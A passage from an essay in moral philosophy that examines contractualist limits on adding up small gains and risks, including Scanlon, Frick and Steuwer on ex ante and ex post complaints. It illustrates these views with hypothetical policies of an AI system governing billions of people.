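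The philosopher Richard Arneson, discussing Gaus's view in Cato Unbound's *Toleration and Fundamentalism* (2011), argued that if Christian fundamentalists had an equal part in shaping society's basic principles, those principles would almost certainly be unjust. Gaus would therefore have to filter people's views before counting them.

Gaus replied that philosophers are poor judges of which beliefs are crazy. He did not find it obvious that believing the Bible is the word of God is stranger than appealing to natural rights or moral intuition, as philosophers do, and he cited an economist, Ken Binmore, who thinks there is nothing sensible in Kant's writings. We have to draw a line somewhere, but that does not entitle us to draw it around our own doctrine. If we exclude people, we can still defend ourselves against them, but we cannot claim to be giving them reasons to comply, and they are no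 longer full members of our moral community.

Gaus could therefore say that Scanlon has not escaped the problem, because somebody must still decide whether an objector's reasons are sufficient. When Scanlon's designer tells a dissenter that her objection fails, she may see only a powerful person who is sure of his own judgement. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason* (2013), Gaus went further, holding that the truth about social morality depends on what some group of people can endorse. He would then be unlikely to accept that the ungenerous man is simply mistaken.

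This reply is serious, especially when the person judging the reasons also controls an AI system that governs billions of people. But it does not help people who need aid. Their treatment would depend on the least generous person whom nobody could dismiss as unreasonable, and he would not have to consider their needs. Scanlon's dissenter has to consider how her objection would burden others. This requirement gives her less power, but it also protects her when she needs help and someone else objects.

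### Eight million against one thousand

Bilateral comparison can also defeat a minority with a heavy burden, as it did in the case of the one woman with an undetected heart condition. Suppose monitoring would spare 1,000 such patients an early death, again counted as a loss of 1,000 units each. The 8 million objectors, including Ruth, would lose 100 units each, and nobody else would gain or lose anything.

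The patients still win against the dissenters on the bilateral test, even though the patients may never have campaigned for monitoring and may not know that they are ill.

A designer who added up the complaints would side with the objectors, by 800 million units to 1 million. The objectors in the original example needed protection from the total, but here the rule against adding complaints takes away the protection the total would give them.

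Under Scanlon's revised view, the outcome depends on whether an objector's loss is relevant to an early death. If it is not, the patients win as before. If it is, the numbers favor the objectors, who outnumber the patients 8,000 to one. By simple addition, ten losses of 100 would offset one loss of 1,000. Even if it took a thousand objectors to offset each patient, 1 million would offset all the patients, leaving 7 million whose reasons were not offset.

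The objectors' losses are probably relevant. If Ruth could save a stranger only by giving up her community and faith for good, most people would probably think she may refuse, which is enough for Voorhoeve's test. Her loss also seems closer to paraplegia than to a sore throat. If so, none of the patients could reasonably reject a ban on monitoring, and the designer may leave the services as they are. To show that monitoring would be *wrong*, Ruth would also have to argue that the other objectors' reasons offset the patients' reasons. Scanlon has defended that step only for cases with equal stakes.

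This judgement could change if most of the 100 units came from inconvenience, or from the loss of power that Karl complains about, because the objection might then be irrelevant compared with a death, even though the number was the same. It could also matter whether the system had promised the patients early diagnosis.

Under CEV, the objectors win by 800 million to 1 million if everyone cares only about their own stake. But most people do not want strangers to die young. If each of the nearly 8 billion bystanders wanted the patients saved with a strength of just 0.1, they would add about 799 million to the patients' side, and the patients would win by 800.2 million to 800 million, unless a "no" had extra weight or the bystanders felt as much sympathy for the objectors. Scanlon's test excludes the bystanders because monitoring would not affect their lives, whereas under CEV their concern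 for the 1,000 patients could decide what happens to the 8 million objectors.

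## What is lost when small gains to billions cannot be added

Because a strict ban on adding complaints ignores how many people stand to gain a little, there is no limit to the total gain that others may have to forgo to protect the objectors. In the original monitoring example, forbidding monitoring spares the 8 million objectors a total loss of 0.8 billion units, while everyone else forgoes a total of 7.992 billion. For each objector who avoids a loss of 100, other people together forgo 999.

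If a unit is a minute saved every day for 50 years, it gives a beneficiary about 304 hours, or 38 eight-hour working days. On this scale, the beneficiaries would lose 277.5 million years in total if monitoring were forbidden. An objector's loss is as bad as losing about three and a half years of her time, and the objectors' losses total about 28 million years.

A contractualist will point out that nobody lives through the 277.5 million years, but each beneficiary would have had the 38 days.

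### Two kinds of tyranny

One might look for a compromise in which tiny gains to many people never justify a great loss to one, but large gains to many can justify a small loss. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved that such a compromise is hard to reach. Given some standard assumptions, anyone who says that a tiny gain to any number of well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off must give the worst off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them means a great loss for any number of well-off people. They call allowing the sacrifice the tyranny of aggregation, and full priority the tyranny of non-aggregation.

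Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, give a version with four conditions that cannot all hold:

- *Priority.* For any gain to one of the worst off, there is a loss small enough that we should give her the gain even if everyone who is best off suffers that loss, however many of them there are.
- *Some adding.* In a large enough population, a change is an improvement if one person loses little enough and everyone else gains enough.
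- *Replication invariance.* If one distribution is at least as good as another, it is still at least as good when we copy both populations the same number of times.
- *No circles.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, then C is not better than A.

The priority condition is much weaker than Scanlon's 1998 ban because it protects only the claims of very badly off people, and only from being outweighed by tiny losses to very well-off people.

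In one illustration, 100 of 500 people have nothing and the other 400 have 200 units each. At each step, one poor person gains 3 units and every rich person loses 1.

| | The 100 poor people | The 400 rich people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all have 0 | 200 each |
| After 1 step | one has 3, the others 0 | 199 each |
| After 2 steps | two have 3, the others 0 | 198 each |
| After 100 steps | all have 3 | 100 each |

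If a loss of 1 is small enough for the priority condition to apply, every step is an improvement, so the start cannot be better than the end. Now take a group of five people, one with 3 units and four with 100. If the one dropped to 0 and the four rose to 200, anyone who allows some adding should call that an improvement. A hundred copies of this group make up the original 500 people, so by replication invariance the start is better than the end, contradicting the first result. The proof works whatever numbers we choose for a small loss and a large gain.

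The contradiction arises because the same 400 people lose at every step, while each poor person gains only once. By the end, the rich have given up 40,000 units between them and the poor have gained 300.

At least one condition therefore has to go:

| Condition given up | A view that gives it up | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Utilitarianism | Tiny gains to enough of the best off can justify a great loss to the worst off |
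| Some adding | Helping the worst off first, then the next worst off, and so on | The smallest gain to the worst off outweighs huge gains to everyone else |
| Replication invariance | Counting each person twice as much as the next better-off person | Copying the whole population can reverse the verdict |
| No circles | Comparing individual complaints two options at a time, as Nagel and Scanlon proposed | Every available option may be worse than some other |

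Counting each person twice as much as the next better-off person protects the worst off, because her weight is always greater than everyone else's combined. With weights of 2 and 1, two people with 5 units each score 15, while a pair with 3 and 10 scores 16, so the unequal pair ranks higher. If we add an identical copy of each pair, the ranking reverses, with the equal group scoring 75 and the unequal group 66. A global system that used this method might therefore have to reverse a policy because an identical second country had joined.

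Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, asks whether it matters if we count the people who gain or measure their share of the population. A rule under which large gains to some fixed number of people justify a small loss to one person conflicts with the priority condition even without replication invariance. A rule that requires gains to a fixed share of the population can be consistent with the condition only if we give up replication invariance. This favours rules based on shares for a system that serves billions, because a number that seems large in one country may be a tiny fraction of the world's population, as with a million people, who are one in 8,000.

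These results cover theories that judge options solely by how much each person ends up with. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that such a theory treats forcing a person to go jogging the same as persuading her to go, if the benefits are equal, and they don't accept it as a complete view. A contractualist can add that Ruth's wish to decide for herself and what the system owes her also matter. This helps him in some cases, but the problem returns whenever the options differ only in the size of people's benefits.

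Asking which options are permissible instead of which are better doesn't help. If the designer could choose any stage in the example, none would be permissible. Every stage before the last would be impermissible because the next one was available, and the last because the start was available.

One way around this is to measure each person's complaint against the best result she could get under any available option. There is then always at least one permissible option, but removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change whether the others are permissible. Two of the three authors find this unacceptable, and the third does not.

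### From one death to many headaches

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended adding up harms in a 1997 article on headaches and human lives. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. One death is less bad than some large number of cases of a slightly lesser harm, such as paralysis of all four limbs.
2. One case of that harm is less bad than some large number of cases of a slightly lesser one, such as the loss of both legs.
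3. We can continue through smaller and smaller harms until we reach a mild headache.
4. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
5. So some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

The number of headaches needed to outweigh a death might be too large to matter in practice. If the chain had ten links, and each needed 1,000 lesser harms to outweigh a greater one, the number would be 10³⁰. But if it had nine links and each needed only ten lesser harms, the number would be a billion, and a system that served 8 billion people might well be able to prevent that many headaches.

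Someone who always uses strict bilateral comparison denies the first step, because they hold that no number of cases of paralysis can outweigh one death. This is consistent, but it means letting a million people become paralysed to save one life.

Scanlon's 1998 position was less strict, because it let numbers count when one burden was not much smaller than another. The harms at neighbouring links are close by design, so he could accept each comparison and had to deny the fourth step instead. People who now rely on relevance must do the same, since they think paralysis can count against a death but headaches cannot.

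Denying the fourth step would be absurd for heights, because a person's height doesn't depend on who stands next to them. It is less strange for complaints, since on Scanlon's view the force of a reason depends on the reasons that oppose it. Fleurbaey and colleagues are not persuaded, and regard the condition against circles as about as uncontroversial as a consistency requirement can be. An AI designer has a practical reason to agree with them. If an AI revised its rules one at a time and checked each revision by the bilateral test, it could go through all hundred steps in the example above. It could then compare the end with the start, find that each rich person had lost 100 and each poor person had gained only 3, and return to the start.

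### Gains that add up within one life

Defenders of the restriction can reply that many gains only look small because we count them one day at a time. A minute a day can add up to 304 hours, which is not trivial, and the restriction allows this addition because all the hours go to the same person.

Adding up each person's own gains over time can change the verdict when the burden falls only once. Suppose the system could save everybody a minute a day if one man gave up 200 hours to move his workshop, and an hour matters equally to everyone. If we look at a single day, he can object to losing 200 hours so that others can each save a minute. Over 50 years, however, each beneficiary would lose 304 hours if the workshop stayed, so each has a stronger complaint than he does.

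The reply does not help the beneficiaries of monitoring, because the figures of 1 and 100 are already lifetime totals. An objector's burden also adds up from day to day, so the ratio stays the same.

Adding up each person's gains and losses over a lifetime makes more difference when a system takes many decisions. Suppose it considers 1,000 proposals like monitoring, and each one burdens a different thousandth of the population. If all were adopted, everyone would lose 100 once and gain 1 from each of the other 999, for a net gain of 899. A designer who applied the bilateral test to each proposal separately would reject them all and leave everyone 899 units worse off. But Scanlon's test applies to principles, and nobody could reasonably reject a principle that adopted all the proposals in favour of one that adopted none.

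Losses are not usually spread evenly among minorities. In this example, a person who is on the losing side ten times out of 1,000 ends up 10 units worse off than if the system had adopted nothing. If Ruth's community lost every time, each member would lose 100,000 units while everybody else gained 1,000. A designer who justifies a person's burden by that person's gains elsewhere in life therefore has to track who loses in each decision.

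### Letting the objectors opt out

The monitoring example assumes that the gains depend on complete records. Many real services work well enough with incomplete ones, so the designer could exempt the objectors from monitoring and still let them use the services. How much of the gain is lost depends on how well the services work without the objectors' records. The table assumes that the exemption removes the objectors' whole loss and that they gain nothing from monitoring.

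| Share of the gain that survives | Total gain if objectors are exempt | Net gain if everyone is monitored | Total given up by exempting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 7.592 billion | 7.192 billion | none |
| 90 percent | 7.193 billion | 7.192 billion | none |
| 50 percent | 3.996 billion | 7.192 billion | 3.196 billion |
| 10 percent | 0.799 billion | 7.192 billion | 6.393 billion |

If at least about 90 percent of the gain remains after the objectors are exempted, even a designer who goes by the total will exempt them, and nothing is lost by the ban on adding. If 50 percent remains, he would monitor everyone, whereas a designer who uses the bilateral test would still exempt the objectors, since a beneficiary would lose only half a unit.

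Exemptions raise their own problems. Scanlon's test rules out giving them to a favoured group for no good reason, as with the racial minority who could walk on the lawn. An exemption for anyone who would bear a grave burden is easier to justify, but somebody has to decide who qualifies. If people only have to claim such a burden, those who hardly mind observation may opt out and still enjoy the lower prices that other people's records make possible. Checking the claims would mean investigating the private lives of people who object to being investigated. Exempt people would also stand out, because almost everybody else would have a record.

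These difficulties seem manageable for many services, but some rules have to bind everyone. The system cannot keep a sacred mountain empty and also let 8 million people hold a festival there. The ban's large losses come from cases like these, and how common they would be depends on what the system controls and how it is built.

### Doing nothing is also a choice someone can reject

People can also reject a principle that allows the designer to leave things as they are, so the restriction does not let one unhappy person stop every reform. For example, the 1,000 patients who would die early without monitoring could reject such a principle. The ban blocks only changes that would benefit each person slightly. If one person would lose more from inaction than anyone would lose from change, the same test requires the change.

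Refusing to add small losses to many people can also allow a very large total loss. Sakamoto thinks society should share the cost of a very expensive drug that greatly improves the lives of a few patients with a rare disease. Suppose treating one patient spares her a loss of 100 units and takes 1 unit from each of 8 billion people. On the bilateral test, her complaint prevails, although the total loss to the others is 8 billion units. When another patient needs the drug, the same people each lose another unit. Adding up the losses within each contributor's life eventually stops this, because by the hundredth patient each contributor has lost as much as a patient would without the drug. By the ninety-ninth, though, the contributors have lost 792 billion units in total to spare the patients 9,900.

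Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that Scanlon's theory makes heavy demands on behalf of people in great need. Scanlon had derived the Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ashford used the same reasoning to reach a more stringent principle that also requires great sacrifices, such as giving most of one's income to aid agencies and spending much of one's spare time raising money for them. Even a loss on that scale is usually much less bad than an agonising death, so the person making the sacrifice has the weaker complaint.

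Someone who spends an evening at the cinema, when the time and money could have saved a life, therefore has to explain why the person who died could not reasonably reject a principle that allowed this. Saying that the money was his is not enough, because the system of property also needs a justification that the people who miss out under it could not reasonably reject.

Ashford did not think this counted against contractualism, given how many people are in desperate need. She objected instead that the theory would still demand too much in a better world. The ban on adding at least limits the demands, because nobody has to make a great sacrifice so that many people can each gain a little. Scanlon has argued that versions of his theory without the restrictions would be much more demanding.

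Scanlon's main answer extends his argument about security from organs to aid in general. If people had to give up any benefit whenever somebody else would gain significantly more from it, the rule would also cover their money, time and energy, and nobody could count on keeping anything. He thinks we can reasonably accept a principle that allows people not to follow that rule. People would still have more specific duties, such as rescuing a drowning child when this takes little sacrifice, and he accepts that some of these duties may be quite demanding.

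Scanlon considers the objection that this may seem to protect the comfortable. He replies that people in need also want security, in the form of help they can rely on, and that we have to weigh both. He adds that when we ask how demanding a morality is, we tend to think only about the people who would have to give something up, and that we should also ask whether those who would go without help have sufficient reason to accept what would happen to them.

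The answer works best for organs, where everyone is both a possible donor and a possible recipient. It seems weaker for aid to the very poor. Someone born into extreme poverty may never own enough for others to demand any of it, so protection against such demands is worth little to her, while a reliable claim to help might save her life. Scanlon thinks the limits of our duties to help may be unclear in many cases.

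The designer of a system that distributed medicine and credit to the whole world would still have to limit how much people must give. The system would have records of who needed help and what others would have to give up to provide it, so the demands would never stop. Thomas Nagel doubts that any limit could satisfy everyone in the world as it is. The rich could reasonably reject a principle that took too much from them, and the very poor one that gave them too little, so there may be no principle of aid that nobody could reasonably reject.

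## Harms that are unlikely for each person but certain for someone

Ruth can say beforehand how monitoring would harm her, but many victims of a large system cannot, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Suppose the AI system could balance the world's electricity supply by a faster method that, like monitoring, gives everybody 1 unit of convenience over a lifetime. The method occasionally causes a power surge, and each person has a one in ten million chance of dying in one.

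In a village of 500 people, the chance that anyone dies is one in 20,000, so the villagers would probably never notice the danger. Among 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 10 million, or 800. If the surges strike independently, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 700 and 900, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 10³⁴⁷.

An *ex ante* complaint depends on the risk a person faces before the decision takes effect, while an *ex post* complaint depends on the harm the person ends up suffering. If an early death is a loss of 1,000 units, as it was for the heart patients, each person's ex ante complaint is 1,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.0001 units. Since a unit is a minute a day for 50 years, that is less than two minutes in a lifetime. Ex post, everyone who dies has a complaint of 1,000 units.

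The table compares these victims with 800 patients whose home ventilators would certainly fail under the faster method and whose names the system already has.

| | 800 known patients | 800 people whom surges kill at random |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim's chance of death, judged beforehand | 100 percent | 1 in 10 million |
| Gravest ex ante complaint against the faster method | 1,000 units | 0.0001 units |
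| Gravest ex post complaint against it | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Gravest complaint against keeping the old method | 1 unit | about 1 unit |
| Bilateral comparison, ex ante | Forbids the faster method | Allows it |
| Bilateral comparison, ex post | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Simple total | Allows it, by about 8 billion units to 800,000 | Allows it by the same margin |

### If every victim counts in full

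Scanlon originally measured complaints ex post, by the harm people actually suffer. This measure is attractive because it counts the full loss of someone who dies in a surge, without discounting it for the one-in-ten-million chance she faced. According to Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Scanlon later changed his mind and credited an early version of a paper by the philosopher Johann Frick.

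In 1998, Sophia Reibetanz defended a limited form of this measure. In one of her examples, an unexploded mine endangers a hundred workers, and rescuing them would make the rescuer ill. On her view, we may take a victim's full complaint into account before we know who the victim will be, but only if we know that somebody will come to harm.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, objects that this distinction is too fragile. Suppose a coin toss is certain to harm either A or B. If the coin could also land on its edge and harm nobody, that remote possibility would take away the full complaint, although it changes nothing that matters. In the electricity example, there is a one in 10³⁴⁷ chance that nobody dies, so on a literal reading of Reibetanz's rule, the 800 would not have a full complaint either.

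Steuwer therefore builds a better version for the ex post side. It uses the complaint of "the worst-off person", whoever that turns out to be, discounted by the chance that nobody is harmed. In a world of 8 billion people the discount is negligible, so the complaint stays at 1,000.

The usual objection to measuring complaints ex post is that it forbids too much. Steuwer gives the examples of higher speed limits, large construction projects and air travel, all of which predictably kill somebody. He cites Ashford and Norcross among those who have raised the problem. Ashford, who read Scanlon ex post, thought this helped utilitarianism, because it no longer looks too demanding by comparison.

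One reply is that on this scale people also die if nothing changes. If the faster method prevented blackouts that would have killed 2,000 people at random, each side would include someone with a complaint of 1,000, and on Scanlon's 2025 view the greater number would prevail. This is an inference from his discussion of the swimmers, but it suggests that the ex post measure need not stop a designer from making changes that save lives. It would still rule out causing deaths for the sake of convenience, however few the deaths and however great the convenience.

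Steuwer also shows that the verdict depends on how many people a single decision covers. In his example, a pollutant in California's groundwater will make every resident lose a little finger, and a chemical that neutralises it has a one in forty million chance of killing each person. If the state permits the chemical for all forty million residents, somebody will probably die. If Santa Barbara County permits it for its 450,000, the chance of a death is only slightly over 1 percent. Every county could therefore permit the chemical while the state could not, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

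The electricity example has the same problem. If the world is divided into a million villages of 8,000 people, each deciding for itself, the chance of a death in any one village is about 0.0008. The worst-off villager's complaint is then 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit that each of the others would gain. Every village is therefore permitted to adopt the faster method, and if they all do, about 800 people will die. But a single system serving the same people is not permitted to adopt it. A defender of the ex post measure could answer that Scanlon judges general principles, and that a principle permitting every village to adopt the method also has 800 victims. That removes the inconsistency, but it means a village must reject a risk its own residents would happily take, because people elsewhere are taking it too.

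The ex post measure also has trouble when a single failure would kill everyone. Steuwer compares three ways of endangering forty million Californians, each of whom has a one in forty million chance of dying. A giant roulette wheel kills exactly one of them. Separate guns, one aimed at each person, fire independently, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies. A gas has a one in forty million chance of killing them all and otherwise does nothing. Each method has an expected death toll of one. With the gas, however, there is only a one in forty million chance that anyone dies, so nobody has a grave complaint by either measure. To forbid releasing the gas, we would have to add up tiny complaints, and Steuwer thinks this would commit us to adding up the football viewers' complaints too.

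This matters for a system that governs billions of people, because one faulty update could reach all of them. Suppose an update would give everyone 1 unit of convenience but had a one in ten million chance of killing all 8 billion. Each person's complaint against it would be 0.0001 units, ex ante or ex post, so bilateral comparison would allow the update. Parfit's proposal to admit impersonal reasons would let someone object that the deaths would end humanity, but Scanlon's test excludes that objection.

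### If only the risk counts

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice between the two measures as a dilemma. If objections rest on actual outcomes, the risks that most public policies create become hard to justify. If they rest on expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The second worry is serious because, when everyone faces the same risk and stands to gain the same amount, a contractualist who refuses to add up complaints reaches the same verdict as someone who adds them up. Each person's expected gain is then the total divided by the number of people, so any change that increases the total also improves every person's prospects. In the electricity example, each person's expected gain is 1 minus 0.0001, or 0.9999 units, and the total is 8 billion times as much.

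James chooses the ex ante measure anyway. He argues that a risk is not justified just because everybody can expect to benefit. It must also be true that nobody can reasonably complain about the risks they face. He also points out that which risks are relevant depends on who is deciding. The chance that I will kill somebody on a drive to the shops may be too small for me to consider, but an official who sets traffic rules for thousands of such trips should consider it. The designer of a global system is presumably in the official's position. Knowing about the 800 deaths gives her a reason to look for a safer method, even if no single user has a strong complaint.

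### Frick's vaccines and miners

The fullest defence of the ex ante measure is Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. One of his examples, as Rüger presents it, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The possible vaccines are:

- The *paralysing* vaccine saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The *chancy* vaccine gives every child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance that it will not work, in which case the child dies.
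- The *selective* vaccine keeps 999,000 children in full health but certainly fails for 1,000 children with a particular genotype, and the doctors know who they are.

The chancy and selective vaccines both lead to about 1,000 deaths. On the ex post view, a child who dies has a graver complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the designer should choose the paralysing vaccine over either of the other two. Frick disagrees about the chancy vaccine but agrees about the selective one, because the 1,000 children with the genotype face certain death.

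The argument starts with a single child, and Rüger sets out the calculation for a girl called Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the paralysing vaccine gives Ann 8, while the chancy vaccine gives her a 99.9 percent chance of 10, or an expected 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy vaccine. The same is true of every other child, and since the outcomes are independent, helping one child takes nothing from another. If it was right to give Ann the chancy vaccine, it seems odd that this should become wrong because 999,999 other children receive it too. The doctors could tell the parents of a child who died that they had done what was best for that child as far as anyone knew, which they could not say if they had paralysed everyone.

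Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have questioned whether a choice made in ignorance carries this much weight. A guardian with full information who looked after all the children would know that the vaccine was bad for some of them. If we can be sure that such a guardian would object, it is not obvious that we answer the objection by pointing out that we don't know which children those are. This reply is strongest when some fact about the children already determines who will die, because otherwise even full information about them would leave the guardian with the same odds.

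In Frick's other main example, a trapped miner will die unless the company pays for an expensive rescue. The company could instead use the money to reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other workers from 3 percent to 1 percent, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the miner. If there were only one other worker, we would clearly save the miner from certain death rather than reduce that worker's risk by two percentage points. Each of the 100 has only that same claim, and they cannot combine their claims.

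Rüger thinks Frick misdescribes the ex post view here. The chance that at least two of the 100 would die for lack of the safety work is only about 60 percent, so an ex post contractualist who takes probabilities into account need not treat the choice as one life against two. He also denies that counting these risks resembles adding up headaches, because a death that results from many small risks happens to someone, whereas no one suffers the sum of many headaches.

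Frick's rule is very hard to accept when enough people are involved. Suppose the AI system could either save one known patient or reduce every person's risk of death by one in ten million, saving about 800 people. Ex ante bilateral comparison favours the patient, whose complaint is 1,000 units, against 0.0001 for each other person. Even if the second option reduced everyone's risk by one in a thousand and saved 8 million people, each person's complaint would be only 1 unit, and the comparison would still favour the patient.

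Frick considers a mine with 1,000 other workers, where the rescue would mean about 20 further deaths, and concedes that his view "goes too far." He would let the effect on general well-being override the complaints at some point. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist could do the same, for example because a million paralysed children is a far greater loss of well-being than 1,000 dead ones. If either side may appeal to total well-being whenever its own test gives a bad result, neither test explains much.

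The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew attention to a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) thinks the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not in all of them, and that it cannot provide a complete ethics of risk.

### Small risks taken many times

Joe Horton, whose dilemma for limited aggregation involved adding people to both sides, also argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when risks and repeated decisions are involved. The electricity example is not his, but it can illustrate this difficulty. Suppose the system switches people to the faster method one at a time. For each person, the convenience is well worth a one in ten million chance of death, so every decision seems right. After 8 billion decisions, about 800 people have died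 so that the rest could have the convenience. Yet if the designer had to kill 800 people in a single decision to provide the same convenience, limited aggregation would forbid it, because it treats convenience as irrelevant when lives are at stake.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the conflict does not depend on risk, since the same arguments work when every outcome is certain. In Wu's view, Horton's argument relies on principles about how decisions at different times should fit together, and we should reject these principles. They conflict, for example, with the ordinary belief that people may favour themselves to some extent.

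Wu's reply may make limited aggregation consistent, but it is less reassuring for an AI system, which might make billions of separate decisions a day. If a series of permissible decisions can add up to something that would be wrong as a single decision, checking each decision separately won't protect the people who die. James's official could instead assess the whole series as one policy, but a policy that gives each person the same small risk and the same gain would also pass his test.

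### Victims whom nobody has identified

Frick forbids the selective vaccine because the doctors know which children it will fail. In Rüger's version of the case, the doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 with the genotype, but the computer holding the results has broken down and nobody can match the results to names. As far as anyone can tell, the selective vaccine now gives each child the same 99.9 percent chance as the chancy one, so by Frick's reasoning it becomes permissible.

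Rüger rejects the view that it matters whether we know who the victims will be. He imagines two vaccines, each certain to fail for a different 1,000 children, who will die. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick one at random. Before we use it, somebody repairs a database and we learn which children it would fail. If knowing their names mattered, we should now switch to the vaccine whose victims are still anonymous. He thinks this would be an arbitrary second lottery that favours the children we can name over children who are just as certain to die.

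A further case shows how this can allow the kind of trade that contractualists want to avoid. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one in each, and 25 of the boxes are made of extra-heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the one weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, where breaking glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist will save her, because a loss of 10 is far worse than a loss of 0.5.

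If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, the prospects for each hostage are as follows:

- If the villain shoots at the 25 strong boxes, each hostage can expect 9.52.
- If he shoots at the weak box, each can expect 9.62.

Frick's view therefore favours killing the person in the weak box. The result also depends on the number of hostages. With 20 strong boxes, the two options would be equally good for everyone, and with fewer, each hostage would do better if the villain shot at the strong ones. So whether one person dies depends on how many others escape a slight disfigurement, though that number doesn't change anyone's actual injury.

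Frick could reply that this is what it means to take each person's prospects seriously, and that every hostage would choose the same thing. Rüger admits that his objection has little force against someone who is sure that prospects are what matter. But contractualists usually reject utilitarianism because it would sacrifice Zeta to spare others a minor harm, and it would be surprising if painting the boxes made that sacrifice acceptable.

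### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer's solution keeps the ex ante measure but applies it to people whose fate the facts have already settled, even if nobody can name them. In his first example, the government can stop a comet only by releasing a hazard over Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or over California, where it will kill the one resident among forty million who has a particular genetic predisposition. That person is certain to die, even though we don't know who it is, so Steuwer counts the complaint in full and would release the hazard over Florida.

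If a truly random roulette wheel will choose which Californian dies, no particular person is the victim beforehand. Each Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying, and Steuwer thinks the government may let the wheel spin to spare Bob's leg. He points out that a president can address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be" and mean one particular person, but if she addresses whoever the wheel is going to kill, she is not yet speaking to anyone. If she sacrificed Bob's leg to stop the wheel, he could ask for whose sake she did it, and there would never be an answer, because the wheel would never spin.

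He calls victims of the first kind *doomed* and victims of the wheel *luckless*. The difference affects what we can say to them afterwards, since a luckless person had a real chance of escaping. Steuwer supports this with a Second World War story that may not be authentic. Only one in four crews at an Allied air base could expect to survive their missions. Under a proposed plan, half the pilots would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the others stayed behind. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the base refused. The refusal seems right even if nobody knew which planes lacked fuel. A critic might say that drawing lots would have given every pilot a real chance of escaping. Steuwer answers with a test of Frick's, that each successive act must be justifiable to everyone. Sending a pilot out in a plane that cannot return fails this test, however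 fairly he was chosen.

Frick and Rüger both deny that the distinction matters. Rüger adds that real randomness may not exist, in which case everyone who dies was doomed. Steuwer replies that chances depend on the level of description. The physics of a coin toss may be deterministic, but a person can only choose to flip the coin, not to flip it with a force of exactly 0.18345 newtons, so at the level of people's actions the result is still a matter of chance. The same is true of most road accidents.

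Steuwer's view also favours victims whose fates are settled when there are very few of them. If the roulette wheel killed ten people instead of one, each Californian's risk would be one in four million, and he would still save Bob's leg. Many people would rather save the ten. But it also seems right to save Bob's leg before sparing everyone in the state a two-month limp, and to accept a vaccine that kills ten people at random in order to spare everyone the limp. These three preferences form a cycle, which Steuwer avoids by rejecting the first. He argues that describing the choice as ten deaths against one leg already assumes the ex post measure, and that the choice is really between one person's leg and a tiny reduction in risk for very many people. He allows that enough random victims could override the test, as many philosophers allow that enough deaths could override a right, but he does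 not say how many.

### Which minorities keep their protection

The ex ante measure matters most to a dissenting minority when a system's dangers fall unevenly. If the 800 deaths would all occur among 800 ventilator patients, those patients can object as strongly as anyone, and the convenience of billions does not outweigh their objection. If the deaths would instead occur at random, nobody can object strongly.

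Between these extremes, a group can go unprotected even when everybody knows it will suffer. Suppose all 800 deaths would occur among the 8 million people who object to monitoring, because their old houses lack surge protection. Each of them faces a one in ten thousand risk, which is a loss of 0.1 units, while the other users would each miss a gain of 1 unit, so the objectors have the weaker complaint ex ante. Their complaint would be stronger only if each faced a risk greater than one in a thousand, which means the 800 deaths would have to fall on a group of fewer than 800,000 people. A larger minority would therefore get less protection than a smaller one that suffered the same number of deaths.

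The 8 million could add that the system puts them in danger for other people's benefit, much as the tenants in the courtyard example could object that the landlord had picked them by race. Steuwer accepts complaints about unequal chances in a different case, where they decide between claims that are otherwise close. Applying this to the 8 million is an inference, and nobody has suggested how much an unfair distribution should add to a loss of 0.1.

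Risks scattered at random are easier to defend, provided that the people who bear them also benefit. Steuwer notes that an American's lifetime chance of being struck by lightning is a little over one in 180,000, more than 50 times the risk from the surges, and most of us take comparable risks to save a little time. But some people may refuse the service and still live near its power lines, and the designer cannot tell them that the risk was in their interest. Bilateral comparison would still allow the service, since 0.0001 is less than 1, but without the justification that made Frick's vaccine example persuasive.

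*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante measure also cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices deserve reasonable compensation. On that measure, if the designer fully justified the risk beforehand, the person who died has no stronger complaint than anyone else. The ex post measure more easily explains why those who gained from the faster method should pay something to those who lost most by it.

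### Choosing not to find out

Better prediction can strengthen a complaint without changing who dies. Suppose the system discovers that the surges are dangerous only to 80,000 people in homes with a particular kind of wiring, and that one in a hundred of them will die. Before the discovery, everyone had a complaint of 0.0001 units. Now each of the 80,000 has a complaint of 10 units, more than anyone's gain of 1, so the ex ante verdict changes from allowing the faster method to forbidding it.

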